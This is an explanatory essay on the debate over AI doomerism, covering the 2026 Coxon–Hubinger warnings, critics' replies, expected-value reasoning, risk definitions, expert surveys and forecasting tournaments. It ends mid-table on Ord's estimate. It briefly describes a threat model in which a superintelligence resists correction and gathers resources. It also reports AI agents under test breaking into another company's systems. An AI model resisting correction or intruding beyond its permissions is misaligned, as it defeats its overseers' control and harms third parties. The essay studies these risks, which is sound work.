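# AI doomerism and its critics: how much weight to give worst-case scenarios when setting priorities on AI risk

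## What the dispute is about and who takes which side

AI doomerism is a mostly pejorative name for the belief that artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics accuse people who hold this belief, called doomers, of chasing unlikely, theoretical problems and neglecting harms that AI systems already cause, such as fraud, discrimination, false information and loss of privacy. Doomers reply that the worst outcomes deserve priority even at a modest probability, because humanity would lose so much. The two camps compete to shape the same laws and to win the same research money and public attention, so the dispute bears on what governments and funders should do first.

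### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence, a system more capable than the best human minds. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread, which drew over 110 million views according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

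Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to do what its makers intend), backed Coxon within a day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Both men were warning about future systems rather than the chatbots of 2026. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems and do it faster than people can supervise. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that current models could do a lot of damage by hacking but could not outsmart humanity, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders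 Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied quickly in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted his account of what people inside the companies think. But he argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would get from there to killing every last human, and he said he had never seen a doomer do so with any sophistication. Coxon partly conceded the point in a post reproduced in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, admitting that specific scenarios are very hard to convey and that he needs to work on it.

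By 14 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had also called for a slowdown. Natasha Lennard, who writes for The Intercept, responded to them in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). She declined to guess what the executives believe, but argued that talk of existential risk conveniently spares them from dealing with known harms and came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, asked why journalists had assumed that the people who make a technology are the best judges of where it leads. He thinks the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the question, and he treats the numbers as secondary.

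### Where the quarrel comes from

Very little in those posts was new. El Louadi's critical study *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces the underlying argument to a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this argument, a machine that can improve its own design sets off an "intelligence explosion" that ends in a superintelligence whose goals are fatal to us.

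The argument entered politics in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In a passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories asked whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might replace us. They also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The four researchers who wrote that paper responded three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that these were overshadowed by fearmongering and hype. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency,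 accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later, a one-sentence statement called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). Marcus, who had signed the March letter, did not sign this one. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why these people were working on the technology at all if they really believed in an existential risk. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply from the following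 day, concludes that industry leaders who expected current systems or their immediate successors to wipe us out ought to shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments.

The journal *Nature* then took the critics' side in an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied that the editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong. They argued that if a leading journal tells its readers to stop discussing a danger that turns out to be real, the mistake could be enormous, and that influential actors should weigh this before speaking. Much of the case for giving weight to worst-case scenarios rests on this argument, which does not claim that catastrophe is likely.

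Between 2023 and 2026, the dates in the warnings moved closer, and the warnings now came from staff who had quit or who were contradicting their employers' tone. The people giving these warnings could also cite a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Four positions

"Doomer" is too broad a label to sort people by. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the godfather of the camp. But Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* applies the label to 20 interviewees, including Hinton, his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. The label therefore covers both someone who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and someone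 who thinks disaster is nearly certain, and it doesn't indicate what either would do about it.

The worst-case-first view is that preventing existential catastrophe should have priority in work on AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares hold it, as does Coxon, who wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous and who would consider a temporary ban on making models more capable. A high estimate of the risk does not by itself commit anyone to this view, so what people would do is a better test of which side they take. Hubinger's posts give a probability but do not rank priorities. The signatories of the 2023 statement compared extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not with other AI problems such as biased hiring software.

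The present-harms-first view gives priority to harms already occurring. "Stochastic Parrots" takes this view, as do Lennard and, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic. Ball lists harms ranging from online slop and stolen intellectual property to lost jobs and the power of the AI companies, none of which requires a superintelligence. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues take a milder position in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They think extinction by a rogue AI is possible but extremely unlikely. They would let some research on it continue, and object only to ranking it among the world's top priorities.

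Others do not choose between today's harms and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that society should discuss both, and that work on today's problems could also help to prevent extinction. Bengio's recent remarks fit this position. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, he spoke to WIRED in November 2026, warning about the concentration of power among companies and states and asking for a slowdown in building the most advanced systems. Richards and colleagues object that legislators and researchers have limited attention, so calling everything a priority does not settle what should come first. Evidence can test how far one concern crowds out the other.

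The last position is that both fears are overstated, though it is hard to find anyone who fully holds it. The investor Peter Thiel comes close. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* recounts his warning that overregulation born of fear could do more harm than good. Yann LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, dismisses the fear of extinction. So does Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator who debated Liron Shapira in November 2026. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan puts his p(doom), his personal probability that AI causes existential catastrophe, at "literally zero" by 2050, because he thinks competition and the cost of data centres will stop any single AI from taking control of the future. He also sees a 5 percent chance that a silicon substitute will replace every human body by the same year, which many people would call doom. A p(doom)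 therefore means little unless the person giving it says what event it covers and by what date.

Some serious participants fit none of these camps. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in autumn 2026, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. Its writers have spent their careers arguing against environmental apocalypticism. The essay calls for attention to catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm from which humanity could perhaps recover, especially where people misuse the tools. It argues that a nuclear war AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. Marcus is also hard to place, because he calls the extinction story absurd yet signed the letter asking for a pause.

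### Improbable, too far off, or good for business

Critics of doomerism make at least three complaints, often together. Marcus, like Richards and colleagues, mainly argues that catastrophe is improbable. A second complaint is that it is too far off. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, contrasted present risks with those of a science-fiction future, and according to the reply published the day after the extinction statement, a global priority must be urgent as well as important. The third complaint is that talk of catastrophe serves the companies. Thomas Dekeyser, who studies the history of resistance to technology, said in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that the story of an all-powerful AI helps firms seeking immense investment.

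Any one of these complaints can be true without the others. A disaster may be improbable but only two years away, or nearly certain but a century off, and a warning can be true even if it enriches the person who gives it. Evidence against one complaint therefore doesn't refute the others. Judging how likely the disaster is requires estimates and arguments about how it would happen. Judging how far off it is requires forecasts of AI progress, and judging who benefits requires a record of what investors and legislators did after hearing the warnings.

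The complaint that the danger is remote has also changed since 2023. Coxon speaks of the end of this decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. Critics who make that complaint are now disputing these forecasts and should say so.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The stronger version of the claim that AI warnings are marketing is that the speakers intend them as advertising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approach the stock market, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Anthropic has referred to AI's dangers in its advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July 2026 commercial about asking "hard questions" of the technology.

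The charge of deliberate advertising looks weak, though, in the case of Coxon and Hubinger. Coxon gave up his job, denied that this was a stunt, and said that executives tone down their fears in public. The newsletter Big Technology argues that such warnings would be a massive failure as marketing, because they invite hearings, pauses and resistance to data centres just when both companies must grow fast to justify their valuations. Even Marcus, who thinks the companies are dangerous, sees good reason to believe that at least some of them mean their warnings.

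The weaker version is that the warnings bring in money, whatever anyone intends. Nature's editors argued in 2023 that the picture of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Marcus goes further and says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever doomers raise the alarm. He may be right, but his only evidence is that investment follows the warnings. Nobody in this exchange compares actual investment with what would have come without the warnings, and improving models would attract money anyway. Events in the autumn of 2026 also fit Nature's account badly. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm, and Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. But a few weeks of bad news cannot cancel a decade of investment, so the net effect is unknown.

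People on all sides of the dispute accuse others of bad motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, thinks that science-fiction scenarios help the companies recruit a certain kind of employee. Big Technology observes that whistleblowers can expect podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) treats work in the industry as a reason to trust a commentator less. From the other side, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not taken in how much is at stake. He says that people at Anthropic have, but that the company is locked in a race to get there first because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. That is also his answer to Marcus's old question of why the companies keep building. New Humanist points out that Thiel's warning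 about regulation is easy to dismiss, given his investments in AI firms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of those who argue that extinction should not be a global priority, is a vice president at Google.

If readers discounted everyone with an interest in the dispute, they would have almost nobody left to listen to. Motives do matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word, as Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" does. His posts give no calculation, and Ball is right to ask where the figure comes from. But throwing the figure out only leaves readers knowing less about the danger; it doesn't show that the danger is small. Someone with an interest in warning of a danger may still be right about it, and the way to find out is to examine the evidence for the danger itself.

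### Expected value, and the decision to make

The standard way to formalize Price and Connelly's complaint about the consequences of error is with expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a city might have $1 million to spend and two proposals. The first would stop a wave of voice-cloning fraud that is otherwise certain to cost residents $5 million. The second would protect the water system against a cyberattack that has a 1 percent chance of happening this year and would cost $2 billion.

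The expected loss from the attack is 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million. If the protection halves the chance of an attack, the expected loss falls to $10 million, so the programme is worth $10 million, twice as much as stopping the fraud. The city should prefer it even though the attack will probably never come. If the protection cuts the chance only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the gain is 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million, which is less than the fraud programme would save. The attack is as likely and as terrible as before, but the risk is less tractable, meaning that a given amount of work reduces it less.

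Both sides of the dispute over whether to put worst-case AI scenarios first need an estimate of how much risk the next dollar would remove. Arguing that the worst case is unlikely, or that it would be the end of everything, is not enough to settle the question.

A government, funder or researcher faces the same choice as the city, but with far worse information. A public funder with $100 million a year for AI risk, for example, must decide how much to spend on preventing existential catastrophe, how much on present harms, and how much on work that might reduce both. Before dividing the money, it has to specify which scenarios it is comparing and how probable they are, including some that nobody has observed. It has to put a value on the loss and decide whether to count people not yet born. It also has to decide whether multiplying value by probability is still a sensible rule when the probability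 is tiny or unknown. Finally, it has to consider how soon the harm would come and whether money spent on one problem would otherwise have gone to the other.

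## Say which scenarios are being compared

A funder with $100 million for AI risk needs to say which worst case it means before weighing it against anything else. A worst-case scenario is the most severe outcome that a decision-maker treats as possible, and people in this dispute may mean any of at least five: human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future, a tyranny that never ends, mass death through misuse, or a future so full of suffering that extinction would have been better. Work that would prevent one of these may do nothing to prevent another.

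Writers on both sides of the debate conflate different scenarios. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. They also note that Bengio seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article.

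### Extinction, lost control, tyranny and mass death

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two best-known definitions of existential risk. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition covers risks that could lead to human extinction or to a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

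The definitions mostly agree, but they can differ on AI scenarios. Narayanan thinks it possible that silicon will replace human bodies. That might not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if the new minds flourished, while under Ord's it depends on whether those minds still count as humanity.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups permanent disempowerment by AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove with extinction, because humanity could not recover from any of them. It reserves "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population, about 800 million people, and leaves recovery possible. Neither definition requires anyone to die. Mass unemployment could meet the catastrophic threshold, since people need only be affected.

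Mass death through misuse usually belongs in the catastrophic class. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. If someone used a similar tool to make a pathogen that killed a billion people, seven billion would survive and might rebuild.

To end the confusion, Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" to mean only extinction, since that is what most people arguing about AI have in mind. This would make the term easier to use, but it would exclude a permanent world dictatorship and a future of endless suffering. A funder that adopts the narrow meaning should list those outcomes separately, or it will fund no work to prevent them without having decided to leave them out.

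### Futures worse than extinction

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a future containing vastly more suffering than all of history. Grey and Segerie, drawing on work by Althaus and Gloor, Baumann, and DiGiovanni, describe how AI could cause such a future. If digital minds can feel, a civilization might create trillions of them and make them work under terrible conditions, or run detailed simulations of evolution without noticing that the simulated creatures were in pain.

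A future in which suffering far outweighs everything good is arguably worse than extinction. Extinction ends all human experience, good and bad, so what follows has a value of about zero, whereas the value of such a future is negative. Anyone who would rather not exist than live a life of unbroken torture already accepts this principle, which the s-risk argument extends to trillions of lives.

But priority also depends on probability. Suppose a funder scores a good long future at +100, extinction at 0 and a future of extreme suffering at −1,000. A 10 percent chance of extinction then lowers the expected score by 0.10 × 100 = 10 points. A 1 percent chance of the suffering future lowers it by 0.01 × 1,100 = 11 points, slightly more despite being a tenth as likely. If the funder scores the suffering future at −100 instead, the reduction is only 0.01 × 200 = 2 points, and extinction is a much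 higher priority.

The ranking of outcomes is hard to dispute, but the case for prioritizing work on s-risks is much less certain. It depends on how heavily suffering weighs against happiness, whether minds that do not yet exist should count, and whether software can suffer, which nobody knows. People who accept the argument can also disagree with others who put worst cases first, because keeping humanity alive keeps terrible futures possible along with good ones.

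### Sudden catastrophe and slow collapse

Two funders can fear the same outcome but expect it to come about in different ways. In the scenario Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the usual account, a machine's makers fail to specify exactly what they want. Whatever its goal, the machine can pursue it better by staying switched on and gathering resources, so it resists correction, and it succeeds because it is cleverer than its makers. Ord also treats catastrophe as sudden, describing it as "a single decisive event".

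Her alternative is the accumulative route, in which many smaller harms, none of them existential, weaken the institutions and markets a society needs to recover from shocks. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices give criminals a way in, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust any source of information, so nobody can coordinate repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

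If this could happen, the contrast between present and future harms is less sharp than either camp assumes. Kasirzadeh is arguing against remarks like the one Hinton made to CNN in 2023, that his worries "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, disinformation and insecure software are early stages of the catastrophe. Suppose a $10 million programme to secure power stations prevents $8 million of ordinary damage. Judged by present harms alone, it loses $2 million. If it also lowers the expected loss from a future collapse by more than $2 million, it is worth funding. However, Kasirzadeh says that some social risks have no existential implications, so a funder would need a separate reason to think that, for example, auditing hiring software makes collapse less likely.

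Critics can reply that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity recovered each time. Kasirzadeh raises this objection and answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is evidence that shocks spread quickly, not that their damage is permanent. Her 2040 story ends in war and dysfunction, and she gives no mechanism that would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries. Grey and Segerie, citing a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez, consider a collapse with no recovery extremely unlikely.

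She also considers the complaint that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators should watch for warning signs much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. That is sensible advice, but regulators would need thresholds for when to worry, and she leaves both the thresholds and the computer simulations to later work.

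The accumulative route to a permanent catastrophe is still an untested possibility. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version that is much easier to defend, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity survives. This version justifies some spending to reduce present harms that also make society more fragile.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare AI risks on one scale. It reports a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked mostly in universities and other research organisations. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

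The panel considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that AI might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

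Under business as usual, the panel's average put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, five remained above that line: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12 percent each, and power centralization and inequality and unemployment at 11 percent each. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

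| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
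| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The percentages are averages of what panel members believe. Nobody has observed how often such catastrophes happen, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures as real-world frequencies. The intervals show roughly how far each average might move with a different group of similar experts, so a narrow interval would not show that the experts are right. The intervals in the table also overlap, so the order of the five is doubtful.

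Average severity is an awkward basis for ranking because it treats each level as one equal step. On deaths, level 3 means 1 to 99, level 4 means up to a million and level 5 means more than a million, so going from 99 deaths to a million adds as much as going from serious injuries to a first death. Ranked by average severity, false information is in the top five with only a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe. Misaligned AI, the danger that worries doomers most, is not in the top five, although the panel gave it about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, falling to 9 percent with mitigation.

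A funder should not add the percentages together either, because the same disaster could appear in several rows. An AI that helps someone build a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competitive dynamics is a cause of other harms on the list, such as the release of unsafe systems.

The choice of panel probably also pushed the numbers up. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. The comparison between the two scenarios is also imprecise, because each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" mitigation would involve.

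### How the threshold changes the list

The biggest difficulty with the headline result is the definition of "catastrophic". A risk counted as catastrophic, the top level, if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or one of several other harms, such as a total surveillance state. Taken literally, these thresholds equate one death with a $100,000 loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that their levels may not be equally severe across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

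The financial threshold is low enough for familiar problems to reach it. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the harms already exceeded the lower figure every year. One panel member pointed out that even the higher threshold would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, which could happen in a future that goes well overall. Another wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years.

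Some forecasting tournaments have used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in those tournaments put the probability of reaching it by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. Some of the gap must come from asking different people, but much of it is to be expected when the threshold is 800 times higher.

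Five invented events show what each threshold lets in:

| Event | Delphi study's top level | 800 million deaths | Existential, as Bostrom and Ord define it | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on banks costs $150 billion and kills nobody | Yes | No | No | No |
| An engineered virus kills 5 million people | Yes | No | No | No |
| An engineered virus kills 1 billion people and the survivors rebuild | Yes | Yes | No | No |
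| A world dictatorship lasts for ever without mass killing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Every human dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Defining a worst case by permanence instead of deaths removes some scenarios from the list, such as a virus that kills a billion people, and adds others, such as a permanent dictatorship established without bloodshed. A funder that measures deaths will spend on vaccines and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, while one that measures permanence may care more about who controls the most powerful AI systems.

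The Delphi study is therefore good evidence that many specialists expect AI to cause a wide range of serious problems before the end of 2030. It is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody asked the panel to distinguish extinction from a year of very costly fraud. The study's five-year horizon also excludes slower scenarios, such as Kasirzadeh's scenario of a collapse in 2040.

### Four checks on any claim

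Before using a figure for the risk from AI, a reader can check which outcome it refers to, how many people that outcome would affect, by what date, and through what chain of events. Hubinger's figure and the Delphi panel's are both "more than 10 percent," but these checks show that they are different findings.

Hubinger estimated the chance that every human dies within ten years, and he does not spell out all the steps that would lead there. The Delphi panel estimated the chance of harm by 2030 that might kill a million people, or kill nobody and cost $100 billion, and each expert could imagine a different chain of events. Someone could accept the panel's figure for all 18 risks and still think Hubinger's is far too high.

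The funder should hold its own scenarios to the same standard. "An AI catastrophe" is too vague to estimate. A better scenario is "by 2036, someone starts a pandemic with an AI-designed pathogen, and it kills at least 800 million people," because a forecaster can put a probability on it and a biologist can dispute it.

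## Estimate how likely the catastrophe is

After describing a scenario, a funder needs to estimate its probability, and published estimates vary widely. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, does not rule out extinction by AI, but he told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that it is about as likely as the chance that "aliens might land tomorrow". Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has said one in five and, elsewhere, one in three. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, gives 25 percent in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Hinton called Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade "not unreasonable".

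These figures are hard to compare because Hubinger's covers ten years and Alexander gave no date for his. Researchers seeking firmer estimates have surveyed AI scientists, run forecasting tournaments, and split the catastrophe into steps whose probabilities they could multiply.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example.

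Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) describe the largest round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they collected answers from 2,778 researchers, and they gave different people different versions of the question about extinction:

| Outcome the researchers had to judge | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
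| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites this survey to show that Coxon's warning of September 2026 expressed a common belief in the field. Most of the same researchers still expected the overall effect of AI to be good.

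In the bottom row of the table, the median estimate for extinction through losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction by AI from any cause. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism seems to make people rate the outcome as more likely. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but by 2116 when they asked about automating every occupation.

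Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted for the survey replied, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. Building AI also may not make anyone good at predicting its effects on civilization. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that specialists consistently overestimate the risks coming from their own field. The survey is therefore good evidence that the fear is widespread among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that the true chance is near 5 percent.

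### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's earlier contests identified "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on questions about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, set 89 of them alongside 80 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and had incentives to write persuasive arguments as well as to be accurate. Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023) give the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*:

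| Event before 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument did little to close the gap. In 2023 the institute tried again with two much smaller groups, one worried about AI and the other sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading and debating. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

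In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disputed facts about present AI. They differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect, which explains their disagreement better than stubbornness or ignorance on one side. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. If that is typical, more briefing on current systems will not bring the estimates together. The analysis covers only one podcast, though, and guests may have reasons that they don't give on air.

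Nobody can check a tournament forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. The institute partly got round this by rewarding participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. That encourages care, but a whole group can share the same mistake. The experts were also an unusual sample, because about 42 percent said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement.

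### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that, across this and three other tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

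So the experts' higher estimates deserve more weight than the superforecasters' reputation would suggest, at least on how fast AI improves. It is less clear whether they deserve more weight on extinction. Someone who correctly predicts that machines will soon excel at mathematics can still be wrong that such machines will kill us, and the institute found little relation between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

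The institute's latest panel covers the arrival of powerful AI rather than extinction. In April and May 2026, its experts estimated the chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This meant an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was 80 percent, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still underestimating progress.

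### Multiplying the steps

A figure for the arrival of powerful AI is half of the best-known calculation in the field. In *The Precipice* (2020) Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at one in ten. He explained the figure in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He saw about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about an 80 percent chance that humanity would survive the transition still in charge of its future. That leaves a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if such a machine arrives:

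0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10 percent.

The advantage of splitting the event is that readers can see where they disagree and put in their own numbers:

| Chance of human-level AI within a century | Catastrophe given that AI: 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | **10%** | 25% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 4% | 16% | 40% |

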